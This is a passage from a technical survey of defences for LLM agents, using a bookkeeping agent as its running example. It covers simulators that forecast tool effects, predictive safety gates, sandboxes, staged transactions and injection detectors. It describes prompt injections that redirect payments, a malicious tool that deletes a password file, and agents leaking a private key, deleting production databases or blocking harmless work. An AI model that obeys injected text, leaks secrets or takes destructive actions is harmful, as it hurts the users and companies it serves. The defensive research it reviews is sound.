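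Misleading code looks like a familiar routine but behaves differently. One script resembles a binary search, a standard way of finding a number in a sorted list, but contains a mistake that makes it run forever. Qwen-AgentWorld found the mistake, while CWM gave the answer a correct binary search would have produced. Qwen-AgentWorld got 91% of outputs right in this category and CWM got 31%, so errors on such code seem to depend on the model rather than on simulation itself.

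A simulator can also lose track of earlier changes. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* gives the example of a command that deletes a file. The command may print nothing, but later attempts to read the file should fail. The simulator's session record is meant to preserve such changes, and the simulator treats anything missing from the record as unknown rather than absent. It can mark an old recording as useful only for its format. For instance, last month's bank reply shows how the bank writes a balance, but not how much money the company has today.

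### Whether an injection can fool the simulator

In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues objected to using simulated tools in tests of prompt injection, because the injected text might fool the simulator as well as the agent. They had the same worry about using language models as graders. *False Prophets* partly tests the first worry. In one category, the scripts contain instructions in comments, which are notes for human readers that the computer ignores. One of these scripts calculates 53, but its comments contain instructions to output "error". Qwen-AgentWorld predicted 53 and CWM predicted "error".

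Over the whole category, Qwen-AgentWorld predicted 96% of outputs correctly, so the comments had little effect on it. CWM predicted 55% correctly. Some of its misses were probably ordinary errors not caused by the comments, since it did even worse in every other category, but the published results don't separate the two kinds. Still, the 2024 objection was right about at least one simulator.

Imgrund and colleagues suggest that training a model to predict results, rather than to follow instructions, may teach it to ignore text that has no effect on the result. Comments are the easiest case, since they never affect what a script does and software can strip them out before the simulation starts. A supplier's email is harder, because the simulator may need its contents to predict what the agent's next call will do. A simulator that ignores commands can also still be misled by a false claim,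 such as the one about an archived invoice. And since the attacks weren't adapted to the defence, the 96% is probably too favourable.

The simulator may also create a new way for secrets to leak. It keeps the session history in its context, which may still contain a temporary password that the agent has deleted from the machine. An injection might get the simulator to repeat the password. Even an attacker who can't read the simulator's output might learn something by watching whether the agent goes ahead with an action. Imgrund and colleagues argue that this risk exists but don't measure how often such an attack would work. In general, they advise treating the simulator as an untrusted component, like the agent itself.

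### The same causes in business tools

The bookkeeping agent's tools raise similar problems, even though it doesn't run scripts. Suppose the simulator starts from a balance of €9,000 and predicts that paying the printer €1,240 will leave €7,760. If a direct debit has taken €8,500 overnight, the real payment will fail or put the account into overdraft. Reading the balance just before the simulation would prevent most errors of this kind, but the balance could still change before the payment is made.

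A simulated result can be wrong if another user acts while the agent is working. If a colleague pays the caterer's €380 by hand during that time, the simulator will predict one payment but the company will make two. The script with three competing processes has a similar problem. Checking the ledger again before paying shortens the period in which a double payment can happen. To rule it out, the payment system would have to refuse a second payment for the same invoice number.

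An undocumented rule is harder to deal with because nobody knows to look for it. The bank's software might hold any first payment to a new account for manual approval, yet return "success", meaning only that it has accepted the request. The simulator would predict a completed payment, and the agent would tell the finance channel that the supplier has received the money.

Gupta, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World of Workflows*, studied hidden rules of this sort in ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to manage equipment, support requests and other internal work. Their test system has over 4,000 business rules and 55 automatic workflows. In one example, giving an employee more than three pieces of equipment lowers their security clearance, and the system then takes away equipment that requires the higher clearance. The tool reports success throughout. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude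 Sonnet 4.5 all scored below 30% when asked to predict the resulting database changes. Many of the errors were fairly mundane, such as giving a user's name where the database stores an identifier. These models date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better, but they will still have to guess at any rule that is missing from the simulator's input.

A simulator can make mistakes even when it has all the rules. In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the full stored state and the source code of each tool, then asked them to predict the tool's reply and its changes to the state. The 400 test calls come from 167 programmed environments, including fund management and property booking. With reasoning switched on, the models predicted the state correctly at least 99% of the time when a call changed nothing. They got the whole new state right in only 19% to 25% of cases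 when a call changed something.

The models' replies were often much more accurate than their state predictions. For calls with five changes, and without extended reasoning, GLM-5 predicted 90% of replies exactly but only 2% of the new states. A simulated payment could therefore return the right confirmation but leave the simulated ledger wrong. This may also explain why MIRAGE could reach 93% when it had the source code, since it scored only the replies that a calling program can see, not the hidden state.

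Liu and colleagues found that models often forgot secondary records, such as the log entry that a tool creates when someone returns equipment. Models also invented rules. Given three valid wildlife sightings to store, three models rejected them because of supposedly invalid latitudes, including 38.75. Another called them duplicates made within a minute of each other, although they were more than eleven days apart. The scoring was also strict, and one model that identified all five changes failed because its clock time was about 34 seconds off. Values that exist only at run time appeared in roughly a quarter of the failures on calls with three or more changes, so strictness about clock times can't explain most of those failures.

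A small model trained specifically for this work predicted the state correctly in 45.3% of all cases, compared with 42.3% for the best general model without extended reasoning. Nearly all of its advantage came from calls with one to four changes. On calls with five changes, it was right 2% of the time.

### Seven predictions in a row

The bookkeeping run with two invoices takes six tool calls, and looking up a supplier's details would make it seven. If each prediction is right with probability 0.91 and errors are independent, the probability that all seven are right is

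$$0.91^7 \approx 0.52.$$

This is an illustration, not an estimate for a real bookkeeping agent. The 0.91 is Qwen-AgentWorld's exit-code accuracy on terminal scripts that were built to be hard, not on a chain of business tools. Predicting that a routine `read_file` call will succeed should be easier. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that predicting every change a payment makes may be a good deal harder. The result also depends heavily on the accuracy per call. At 0.99, all seven predictions would be right about 93% of the time.

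Independence is a strong assumption too. One missing fact, such as an unknown rule about new accounts, could spoil several predictions in the same run. Without independence, the accuracy of each call gives only a range for the whole run:

$$1 - 7 \times 0.09 = 0.37 \ \le\ P(\text{all seven right})\ \le\ 0.91.$$

The lower end applies if no run contains more than one error, and the upper end if errors always occur together, making each run either entirely right or entirely wrong. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, gives some evidence of clustering, though in agents rather than simulators. It describes tests in which agents ran a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong and rarely recovered.

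Errors can also carry forward when a simulator builds on its own predictions. A guard that checks one call at a time gets the real output after each call, so a wrong prediction about the first invoice doesn't become input for the second. A simulator that looks several calls ahead has no real outputs to correct it, so small errors feed into later predictions, as *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) explains. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers planted a false fact in a simulator's state. The simulator kept carrying the false fact forward when it worked from one predicted state to the next, but the effect faded when it reasoned about the whole sequence without feeding predicted states back in.

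Errors that carry over from one call to the next don't necessarily change the 52%, which counts only the runs with no errors. They make the other 48% worse, because a wrong balance after the second call can make every later balance wrong. Replacing predictions with real outputs along the way would limit how far errors spread. This is easy for a call that only reads a file, but getting the real output of `send_payment` from the live system means sending the money.

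## Whether predicted consequences make agents safer

A forecast can protect people only by changing what the agent does, so even a correct warning is useless if the agent ignores it or a gate lets the call through anyway. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* therefore examines how forecasts affect whole tasks. The researchers gave four models the same work with and without a simulator, and varied how much control the forecasts had over the agent's calls.

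### Optional advice and an enforced gate

The baseline has no simulator. The agent picks a call and the environment runs it, subject to its ordinary permissions.

With optional advice, the simulator is a tool that the agent may use or leave alone. If the agent submits a proposed call $a_t$, it gets back a forecast $\hat{r}_t$ and chooses again:

$$a'_t = \pi(x_t,\ a_t,\ \hat{r}_t),$$

where $\pi$ is the agent's model and $x_t$ its context. The agent can keep the call, change it or drop it, and nothing prevents it from going ahead against the advice.

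The enforced gate follows SafePred's check-and-revise loop, so every eligible call goes to the simulator, whether or not the agent requests a forecast.

The difference matters most when the bookkeeping agent has already been fooled. If it wrongly concludes that it owes €4,800, it has no particular reason to ask for advice before paying, but the gate checks the payment anyway.

The digital tasks come from HarnessAudit, a benchmark of office workflows, such as filing a compliance report, with rules about which tools, files and information flows are allowed. Its safety adherence score runs from 0 to 100 and falls with each breach, up to a cap. An agent that does nothing breaks no rules, so the score should be read together with task completion, which gives partial credit. The other benchmark, IS-Bench, has household tasks, such as cleaning an electric fan, which the agent should switch off first.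 Its main safety measure is the share of runs in which the agent completed the task and passed the safety checks.

### Results on digital workflows

In the main comparison, the same model served as agent and simulator. Each cell below gives safety adherence, then task completion.

| Agent model | No forecasts | Optional advice | Enforced gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 83.6 | 73.4 / 84.4 | 85.1 / 82.4 |
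| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 88.1 | 70.1 / 88.2 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 85.7 | 62.5 / 84.2 | 74.5 / 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 89.8 | 75.1 / 83.3 | 78.3 / 85.2 |

The gate raised safety adherence for all four models, by between 2.7 and 10.1 points, but its effect on task completion varied considerably. GLM had the largest safety gain, but its task completion fell by 8.4 points. Gemini's task completion did not fall, though its safety gain was small.

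Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The study also tried other simulators and gave each its own baseline, so it reports three scores for Qwen without forecasts: 76.8, 77.4 and 78.8. Runs of the same agent in the same setting can therefore differ by about two points, and Gemini's gain of 2.7 points is not much larger than that.

The gate raised Qwen's safety by 8.3 points when Qwen made its own forecasts, compared with 2.7 when Gemini was the simulator and 3.7 when DeepSeek-V4-Flash was. Optional advice lowered Qwen's safety by 3.4 to 5.9 points with all three simulators, which is harder to attribute to chance.

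The paper's title is more pessimistic than these results alone would justify. The paper claims that safety doesn't rise steadily as forecasts gain influence. On digital workflows, the exception to a steady rise is optional advice, while the enforced gate did help.

### Results on household tasks

In the household tasks, the gate clearly helped only Gemini, whose rate of safe success rose from 20.4% to 33.0%, although its overall completion rate fell by about 4 points. GLM's rate of safe success fell from 28.3% to 21.2%, and the other two models' rates fell by 0.6 and 1.5 points.

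GPT-5.6-Terra never used the optional simulator in a household task, yet its safe success fell from 27.5% to 22.0% when the simulator was available. Forecasts cannot have caused this drop. The tool's description in the prompt may have had some effect, or the drop may be random. Since a gap of about 5 points can arise without any forecasts, GLM's loss of 7 points is hard to interpret.

### Why advice did so little

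On digital workflows, the simulator's advice affected what the agents did but mostly didn't make them safer. The agents consulted the simulator in between 25% (GPT-5.6-Terra) and 47% (Qwen) of runs, and afterwards changed their next call about nine times in ten. The recorded rate at which they turned an unsafe call into a safe one was 20% for Gemini, 16.7% for GLM, 12.5% for Qwen and zero for GPT-5.6-Terra.

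The study's transcripts suggest one reason. In one run, an agent drafted a compliance report and asked for a forecast before filing it, because filing was irreversible. The simulator predicted no violations and a risk of zero. The agent took this as approval and filed the report, but the evaluator recorded a breach of an access rule in the run. In other transcripts, agents without a simulator thought of the dangers themselves. One switched off a fan before cleaning it because of the risk of electric shock.

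False reassurance from forecasts can explain only part of the drop in Qwen's safety score, because Qwen changed its call after 95% of consultations in the study. The transcripts that suggest forecasts make agents complacent are also few and selected.

### What the gate costs

On digital workflows, agents without forecasts used about 135,000 tokens per task, averaged over the models. Optional advice raised this to 288,000, and the gate raised it to 850,000, or 6.31 times the baseline. On household tasks, the gate raised usage from about 45,000 to 141,000 tokens, or 3.15 times the baseline. Optional advice added almost no tokens there because the agents rarely asked for it.

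The gate uses many tokens because each check repeats the task history and the policies, and each blocked call leads to a new proposal and another check. If a check used as many tokens as a proposal, one of each per step would double the total. A factor of 6.31 would then mean about three rounds of proposing and checking per step, though long policy documents may account for some of the increase.

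Chen and colleagues, who designed SafePred, found that it used 1.9 times as many tokens as an unguarded agent when its simulator saw only the last seven steps. They also tested HarmonyGuard, which checks actions against written policies without forecasting their effects. It used 1.2 times as many tokens as the unguarded agent but was as slow as SafePred. DreamGuard's forecasts are numerical, so it uses no tokens to write them out.

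An operator could also skip checks on calls that only read data. In the bookkeeping run with two invoices, three of the six calls only read emails and files, so checking just the two payments and the message to the finance channel would halve the number of checks. However, this would miss an agent that reads a file it isn't allowed to open.

### How high accuracy can hide missed risks

The researchers also tested the forecasts separately from the agents. They gave seven models the first part of a recorded run and a proposed call, and had them predict whether the call was risky and which policies it would violate.

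Suppose a simulator checks 1,000 calls, of which 50 are risky, with these results (the numbers are invented):

| | Predicted risky | Predicted safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually risky | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Actually safe | 10 | 940 | 950 |

Its accuracy is

$$\frac{20 + 940}{1000} = 96\%,$$

which sounds excellent. But recall, the share of risky calls that it catches, is

$$\frac{20}{20 + 30} = 40\%.$$

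Safe calls greatly outnumber risky ones in ordinary work, so accuracy mostly measures how well a simulator recognises safe calls. A program that labelled every call safe would reach 95% accuracy without detecting any risky ones.

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* found that some models' forecasts had fairly high accuracy but weak recall, particularly in household tasks when the models received only general safety guidance or rules extracted from other examples. Giving them the full policy for the task could improve recall. The paper also measured how often a forecast named at least one of the policies actually violated. This matters because a simulator can flag an unsafe call for the wrong reason, and its feedback may then lead the agent to fix something harmless.

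The main argument for predictive guards is that they can catch harm that builds slowly, so the study also tested longer forecasts, with horizons of up to six calls on digital workflows and three in household tasks. A horizon of six meant judging whether the fifth call after the present one would be risky, which requires the simulator to guess what the agent will do as well as what its tools will do. For several models, recall fell after the first call while accuracy stayed fairly steady. But Qwen-AgentWorld's recall held up comparatively well when it judged the later call directly, and some household results recovered at longer horizons.

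Simulating the intermediate steps did not reliably help. When Qwen3.5-27B had the full policy and predicted six calls ahead, working step by step gave it higher accuracy but lower recall than answering directly, so choosing the method by accuracy would have meant missing more risks.

### Removing the meaning from the forecasts

The researchers then kept the gate but changed its feedback. In separate tests, they deleted the simulator's explanation, damaged its key words, or replaced it with unrelated text or uninformative filler of about the same length. They also inverted the forecasts, so that a call judged risky was reported as safe, with matching advice, and a call judged safe was reported as risky. Finally, they replaced the forecasts with feedback from running the proposed call in a sandbox, a separate copy of the environment.

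When unrelated text replaced genuine explanations, Qwen's safety adherence rose from 85.1 to 88.6, but its task completion fell from 82.4 to 71.9. GLM also became safer and completed fewer tasks when its explanations were missing, unrelated or damaged, but Gemini got worse on both measures.

The study reports that safety gains persist under corrupted predictions, but only the text of the predictions was corrupted. The simulator's verdict stayed the same, and the gate still used it. If the simulator flagged a payment as risky, the gate blocked it and the agent received a useless explanation. Qwen and GLM therefore became safer without a useful explanation of why their calls were blocked. Part of the gain may come from having to try again or from doing less.

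Inverting the forecasts changed the verdicts too. The table gives safety adherence, then task completion.

| Agent model | Normal forecasts | Inverted forecasts | Sandbox feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.1 / 82.4 | 90.1 / 13.7 | 84.7 / 78.3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 74.5 / 77.3 | 87.4 / 19.8 | 73.8 / 78.6 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 72.2 / 88.2 | 100.0 / 4.7 | 82.4 / 89.7 |

The invented numbers above show one way that a gate could score higher on safety by doing the opposite of what its simulator recommends. A normal gate would block the 30 calls predicted to be risky and run the other 970, including 30 risky ones that the simulator missed. An inverted gate would block those 970 and run only the 30 flagged calls, of which 20 are risky. It would let through fewer risky calls in total, but the agent would pay almost no invoices. An inverted gate would also let through fewer risky calls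 with any other simulator that catches less than half of them, if blocked calls were dropped.

The sandbox results are more surprising because the feedback came from what the call actually did. Qwen and GLM were no safer than with predicted feedback, but Gemini gained 10.2 points of safety and completed slightly more work. Three models are too few to show which result is typical.

One reason the sandbox didn't help more may be that it checks one call at a time, while a violation can come later in the run. An agent can also fail to act on a correct warning. In one household transcript with ordinary forecasts, the agent proposed pouring water into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked the call because of the forecast hazard and advised switching off the strip first. The agent tried, but the strip had no working switch in that environment, so it proposed pouring again. The second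 forecast also included the hazard of the live strip, but the simulator put the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7, and the gate allowed the call.

### Accurate simulators that agents used badly

In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) studied the same gap by measuring task success. They tested nine models that accept both images and text. The tasks were crossing a frozen lake, navigating to a place, moving objects with a robot arm, and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The simulator was a clone of the environment, so its forecasts were accurate. The agents either didn't know about the simulator, could choose to use it, or had to use it before acting.

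Access to the optional simulator lowered average success for six of the nine models, by 4 to 8 percentage points. One model stayed the same, GPT-5-mini gained 2 points, and GPT-5 gained 1 point. Depending on the model, agents used the simulator in 7% to almost 100% of cases. Llama-4-Maverick, which used it most, also had the largest drop in average success, from 35% to 27%. Making the agents simulate first lowered average success in every task.

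Runs with more simulator calls tended to have worse outcomes. This may be partly because agents ask for more forecasts when a task is already going badly. But Qian and colleagues also found agents planning repeatedly without making progress and misreading the simulated results. They observed that agents tended to simulate a single guess to confirm it, and they recommend simulating several options and comparing them. The agent that filed its compliance report after a forecast of zero risk had also used its simulator to confirm a single guess.

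The set-up may make simulation look worse than it is. In the published procedure, simulated and real moves count towards the same turn limit. An agent that simulates every move first would have only half its turns left for acting, which could explain some of the loss when simulation was required. The tested models also date from 2024 and 2025, and the newest did best with the simulator.

### How the guard designers' results fit in

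Designers of predictive guards report much better results. Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *JANUS*, present a guard called Vanguard, which first writes a summary of where a run is heading and then judges whether it is safe. During training, each summary $S$ earned the reward

$$r^A = (1 - \lambda)\,\mathrm{Sim}(S, s) + \lambda u,$$

where $\mathrm{Sim}(S, s)$ measures how closely it matches a summary $s$ of what actually happened, and $u$ is the average score of the safety judgments based on it. The training therefore addresses the gap between a forecast and its use directly. With $\lambda = 0.5$, an agent protected by Vanguard completed 68.0% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, the same as without a guard. When the reward counted only similarity, this fell to 35.1%, and when it counted only usefulness, to 39.2%.

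Across four benchmarks, Vanguard reduced the average attack success rate from 39.7% to 7.1%. More than half of the improvement came from LPS-Bench, a test of long-term planning, where the rate fell from 84.2% to 7.5%.

The forecasts themselves seem to reduce attack success. On three of the benchmarks, average attack success was 7.2% with Vanguard's own summaries, 12.3% without summaries and 5.2% with summaries of the true future. Some of the increase without summaries could come from removing something the model had learned to use, but a version that never learned to forecast did worse still, at 14.9%. Vanguard also needed to see most of a run to do well. When it could see only the first quarter, average attack success was 28.0%, which is consistent with the finding that distant risks are hard to predict.

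This is consistent with the tests that used meaningless explanations. In those tests, the researchers changed the text after the simulator had reached its verdict, so the changes affected only what the agent read. Vanguard's summary comes before the verdict and helps determine it. A forecast can improve the decision whether to block a call even if reading it does little to make the agent safer.

SafePred's results also look less contradictory when the comparison is with a guard that doesn't predict. On the website attacks in WASP, Chen and colleagues ran HarmonyGuard and SafePred on the same underlying model:

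| Guard | Policy compliance | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| HarmonyGuard | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 97.6% | 97.6% |

Most of the improvement in compliance appeared without prediction, and SafePred's larger advantage was in task completion. The two guards differ in other ways too, so prediction may not explain all of SafePred's advantage. A further test also suggests that the content of the feedback mainly helps the agent complete tasks. On the 44 tasks with long-term risks, removing SafePred's explanations of the risk left compliance at 100%, but the agent completed only 15.9% of the tasks, compared with 22.7% with no guard.

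DreamGuard shows a similar effect in its false alarms. Lin and colleagues removed the step that predicts the state after a call, leaving the guard to judge only the current state. On ASSE-Security, a benchmark of leaks, unauthorised access and injections, this version flagged 76.1% of unsafe runs, compared with 77.2% for the full version, but its false alarms on safe runs rose from 9.8% to 25.4%. Another reduced version flagged every unsafe run but also 92.0% of the safe ones, which makes it nearly as useless as the inverted gate.

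This evidence suggests that much of the safety a predictive gate adds comes from checking calls and making the agent revise them. Good forecasts seem to help more with letting harmless work through, although Vanguard's results suggest that a guard can also use them to catch attacks it would otherwise miss. None of these studies compares its gate with one that blocks the same number of calls at random, which would help separate these effects.

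## Running the real tool in an isolated copy

In isolated execution, the real tool runs in a copy of the environment, or under limits, so that its effects do not reach the live system. This shows what a command does, rather than predicting it. In a copy of the developer's computer, the clean-up script with the unset variable would have visibly deleted the copy's system programs. But the copy would have to match the real machine, because the script would have worked correctly in a container where someone had set the variable.

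Sandbox feedback made only one of three agents clearly safer in the experiment described earlier, so seeing the real effects is not enough. The decision rule applied to those effects also matters.

### Limiting what a running tool can touch

A program must ask the operating system to open a file, start another program or use the network. These requests are known as system calls. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) checks them for agents that write software. In one of the paper's attacks, a tool called `validate_patch` checks a patch, as described, and then silently deletes a system file of group passwords. Nothing in the tool call or its output looks suspicious, but the system call contains the file's name.

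The operating system holds each request while AgentBouncer decides whether to allow it. A preset list of 60 patterns allows routine requests, such as reading shared program libraries, and a cache reuses earlier decisions from the same run. A language model judges the remaining requests. It receives the user's task, the tool call, the agent's stated reason for the call, and the requested operation with the file or web address it targets. It must refuse an unsafe request even if the request seems useful. The less clearly the task needs a request, the more certain the model must be that the request is safe. Network traffic goes through a proxy that shows the model the full web address and the content, because an encrypted connection would otherwise reveal little more than the destination's numeric address.

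Joos and Pradel combined 85 attack goals with four ways of delivering them, and ran the resulting 340 attacks while an agent fixed real software bugs. AgentBouncer cut the attack success rate from 99.41% to 10.59%. When there were no attacks, the agent solved 72.94% of its tasks with AgentBouncer, about the same as the 71.47% it solved without it. Each task took 47 seconds (79%) longer and cost $0.0036 (38%) more. The language model decided only about 8 of some 28,000 requests per task. Joos and Pradel estimate that deciding all of them without the list and the caches would have taken 25.5 hours.

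Fixed limits alone did worse. With the language model removed and everything outside the preset list refused, no attack succeeded, but the agent solved only 8.24% of its tasks and never managed to write a fix into the source files. AgentSentinel, a rival system, watches events as they happen and kills the offending process. It let 33.82% of the attacks through, and in 24 cases the attack had done all its damage before AgentSentinel killed the process.

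Most of the attacks that beat AgentBouncer consisted of steps that weren't clearly harmful on their own, such as reading a sensitive file. In *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe a leak of this kind that they observed with Claude 4.5 Haiku. The user asks the agent to copy a configuration file into a new project and later asks it to publish the project on GitHub. The file contains a private key, so the agent publishes the key too.

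A container with no network access would prevent this leak, but also the publication the user wanted. Adam and colleagues expect users to switch off restrictions like that. They propose small sandboxes inside each tool, wrapped around individual file writes and network requests, with new limits for each call. Code analysis then checks that the tool's developer has not left out any of these sandboxes. So far they have tried the idea on one real tool server.

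For the bookkeeping agent, a check like AgentBouncer's could catch a payment tool that secretly sends invoices to a stranger. But it would probably allow a €1,240 payment to the printer's supposed new account, since the task requires paying the printer and the request appears to do that.

### Staging a task before committing it

Databases have long grouped changes into transactions, which take effect together or not at all. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, apply the idea to an agent's whole task:

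1. **Prepare.** File changes go into a shadow copy, which the agent can read back as though the changes were real. Messages and other outgoing actions go into an outbox.
2. **Validate.** Cordon checks the collected changes and outgoing actions together, along with a record of the earlier results that each one came from.
3. **Commit or abort.** Cordon either moves the file changes into the real folder and releases the outbox, or discards both.

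The condition for committing a transaction $T$ is

$$\text{commit}(T) \Rightarrow \text{valid}(T, C_t) \land \text{staged}(E) \land \text{recoverable}(W, D).$$

Here $C_t$ combines the user's intent, the agent's authority and the operator's policy at time $t$. $E$ is the set of outgoing actions, which must all still be in the outbox. $W$ and $D$ are the file writes and deletions, which Cordon must still be able to reverse. Validity includes rules such as never sending anything derived from a secret to an unauthorised recipient. A person's approval covers one action and one recipient for a limited time.

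Checking the whole task can reveal harm that a check on each call would miss. In one test, a clean-up command deletes many files, all inside a folder where the agent may delete things. An ordinary sandbox lets the command run, but Cordon checks the full set of deletions before any takes effect and blocks them because there are more than the policy allows.

The tests used 45 workflows, each containing a harmful step. An unguarded agent carried out all 45 harmful steps, while Cordon stopped all 45. Defences modelled on existing products and research stopped 14, detected five too late and missed 26. I read this mainly as evidence that the mechanism works as designed.

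Chen and colleagues wrote the workflows themselves, around risks that spread over several steps, and tested each of the nine types of existing defence on only five workflows.

The average task took 25.55 seconds without Cordon and 31.35 seconds with it when a person approved every risky action. When the risky actions were rejected, the average fell to 23.64 seconds because those runs ended early. Every workflow contained a risk, so these times are a poor guide to ordinary work. On samples from two ordinary benchmarks, agents completed about as many tasks with Cordon as without it, but the paper gives no running times for those runs. Cordon also copies the working folder before it runs a command, so large folders slow it down.

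### Undoing an action afterwards

In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early case for letting the agent act and then checking the result, because people often find it easier to judge an outcome than the code that will produce it. GoEX takes the user's request and pairs each action with one that reverses it. The user then looks at the result and decides whether to keep it.

For databases, GoEX offers two kinds of undo. It can hold a transaction open until the user decides, which gives a firm guarantee but may keep other users waiting. It can also make the change immediately and have a language model write the reverse operation. GoEX tests that operation in a container, on a miniature database that the model also writes, so a mistake about the real database could affect both the undo and its test.

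For web services, developers can supply the reverse actions, or the model can propose them. GoEX records which proposals worked, on the principle that the model may be wrong at most once, but even one mistake could be expensive if the action is a payment. Some actions, such as sending an email, have no real reverse. For those actions, GoEX limits the damage by withholding credentials, so that a request to send a Slack message doesn't give the agent access to the user's bank. This wouldn't protect the bookkeeping company, whose agent needs the bank for its ordinary work.

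GoEX relies on Git, a program that records versions of files. Patil and colleagues report no measurements, but Cordon's tests give some idea of how well undo works for files. In 15 trials, Cordon reversed a failed step in a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the task could resume every time. Git's restore command left a median of 73 differences, mostly because it ignores files Git isn't tracking, and the task could never resume. A more thorough Git clean-up succeeded in 12 trials and failed in the three where the agent had changed a file's permissions.

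### Repeating a step without the user's request

Another approach tests why the agent proposed a call. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) runs the model a second time at each step, with the same tool outputs but with the user's request replaced by a prompt to summarise those outputs and carry out any instructions in them. If the agent proposes the same call both times, the call probably came from the content, not the user. The second run reuses the outputs the agent already has, so no tool runs twice.

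MELON raises an alarm if

$$\exists\, c \in \mathcal{C}^o,\ h \in \mathcal{H}: \quad \text{sim}(c, h) > 0.8,$$

where $\mathcal{C}^o$ contains the calls the agent has just proposed, $\mathcal{H}$ contains every call from the masked runs so far, and sim measures how similar two calls are in meaning. MELON keeps the older masked calls because the masked run may reach the attacker's task before the real run does.

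On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, MELON cut the average attack success rate from 16.06% to 0.24%. Utility under attack also fell, from 69.08% to 58.78%, partly because MELON ends the whole run when it detects an attack. It roughly doubles the cost of model calls. Of 66 attacks that it missed across three models, 73% worked through what the agent told the user, for example by persuading them to buy something expensive, so there was no tool call to compare.

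The paper's title calls the defence provable, which refers to a version with $n$ different masking prompts. If the average similarity score is $\mu_V$ under attack and the threshold is $\theta < \mu_V$, the chance of missing the attack is at most

$$\exp\left(-2n(\mu_V - \theta)^2\right).$$

With $n = 100$, $\mu_V = 0.7$ and $\theta = 0.5$, the bound is about 0.0003. But it assumes that the masked runs make independent errors, which is doubtful when the same model reads the same text 100 times. An attacker could also look for wording that pushes $\mu_V$ below the threshold, where the bound no longer applies.

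Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSentry*, add a second change to the context. Their system finds the passages that seem to give the agent orders, removes them, and repeats both the normal and the masked run. It then computes two scores:

$$S^L = \hat{p}_{\text{user}}(a) - \hat{p}_{\text{user, cleaned}}(a), \qquad S^M = \hat{p}_{\text{mask}}(a') - \hat{p}_{\text{mask, cleaned}}(a').$$

Here $a$ is the call the agent proposed, $a'$ is the call from the masked run, and $\hat{p}$ is the share of repeats that produce the call. AgentSentry raises an alarm if both scores are positive, meaning both calls become less frequent once the suspicious passages are gone. Other rules cover influence that builds up over several tool outputs or takes effect later. After an alarm, the agent continues from the cleaned text, and AgentSentry allows a new call only if the user's request, the trusted state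 or the remaining content supports the call's arguments.

Zhang and colleagues tested AgentSentry on a larger version of AgentDojo with three models and observed no successful attacks. Average utility under attack was 76.10%, and AgentSentry intervened wrongly in 2.06% to 5.15% of ordinary tasks. It needs two model runs for each tool output, or four if there is something to remove. With GPT-4o, they measured 30.25% utility under attack for MELON and false alarms in 23.71% of ordinary tasks, compared with 9.28% in MELON's own paper. The attacks and the benchmark version differed, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. *CausalArmor* saves work by cleaning the context only when an untrusted passage influences a call more than the user's request does. In the same GPT-4o tests, it intervened in 57.73% of ordinary tasks.

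Both MELON and AgentSentry should detect the demand for €4,800, because the masked run would probably try to pay it too. MELON would then stop the run and leave the printer unpaid, while AgentSentry would remove the demand and carry on. The changed account number is harder to catch, since AgentSentry doesn't treat a factual claim as an order merely because it affects an action. The sentence about the printer's new bank could therefore stay in the text and even count as support for the payment.

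A genuine invoice could also trigger a false alarm, since it is a request for money. The masked run is told to carry out any instructions it finds, so it might propose paying the printer €1,240, as the real run does, and MELON would wrongly report an attack. All nine of MELON's false alarms with GPT-4o came from tasks where the user had asked the agent to follow outside instructions, such as a to-do list on a website. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats* warns more generally that many defences do well on existing benchmarks by suppressing context, then fail on tasks that depend on it.

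### What the bookkeeping agent can stage

Suppose the agent also records each payment in a ledger file. Its three kinds of action differ in how far anyone can hold them back or reverse them:

| Action | Before it takes effect | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the ledger | Write to a shadow copy, then commit or discard | Restore the old version |
| Post to the finance channel | Hold in an outbox | Delete the message, though colleagues may have read it |
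| Pay a supplier | Hold in an outbox, or send to a mock bank | Ask for the money back |

Holding all the payments until the end makes bad ones easier to spot. The duplicate payment to the printer would be in the outbox with the first one, and a simple check could find two payments with the same invoice number. The €4,800 payment would stand out because it has no invoice.

However, the agent may need a payment's result before it can continue. While the payment is in the outbox, the software can only report that the payment is waiting or invent a confirmation, and an invented confirmation has the same problems as other simulated results. The order of release also matters, because if the summary goes out first and the bank then rejects a payment, the finance team will have read something false.

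### Where the copy falls short

The company can copy its own files, but it can't copy its bank's systems. If the copy is connected to the bank, `send_payment` makes a real payment. If it isn't, the call will fail or go to a mock, which may not share the bank's rules about new accounts. Patil and colleagues suggest that services should offer a dry run, which reports what a request would do without carrying it out. Some cloud platforms already offer this. Cordon can't help with a tool whose effects it can't observe, and a tool on someone else's server may change things there that no local check can detect.

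Credentials present a similar choice. Many tools won't run normally in the copy without working passwords and keys, but including them means that a mistake in the network settings can turn a test into a real action. Joos and Pradel cite reports of coding agents deleting production databases, and in 2026 laboratories disclosed that misconfigured test environments had let agents reach real organisations. GoEX replaces secrets with placeholders in the text the model reads, and gives the container only the keys a task needs. This hides the keys from the model, but code in the container can still use them.

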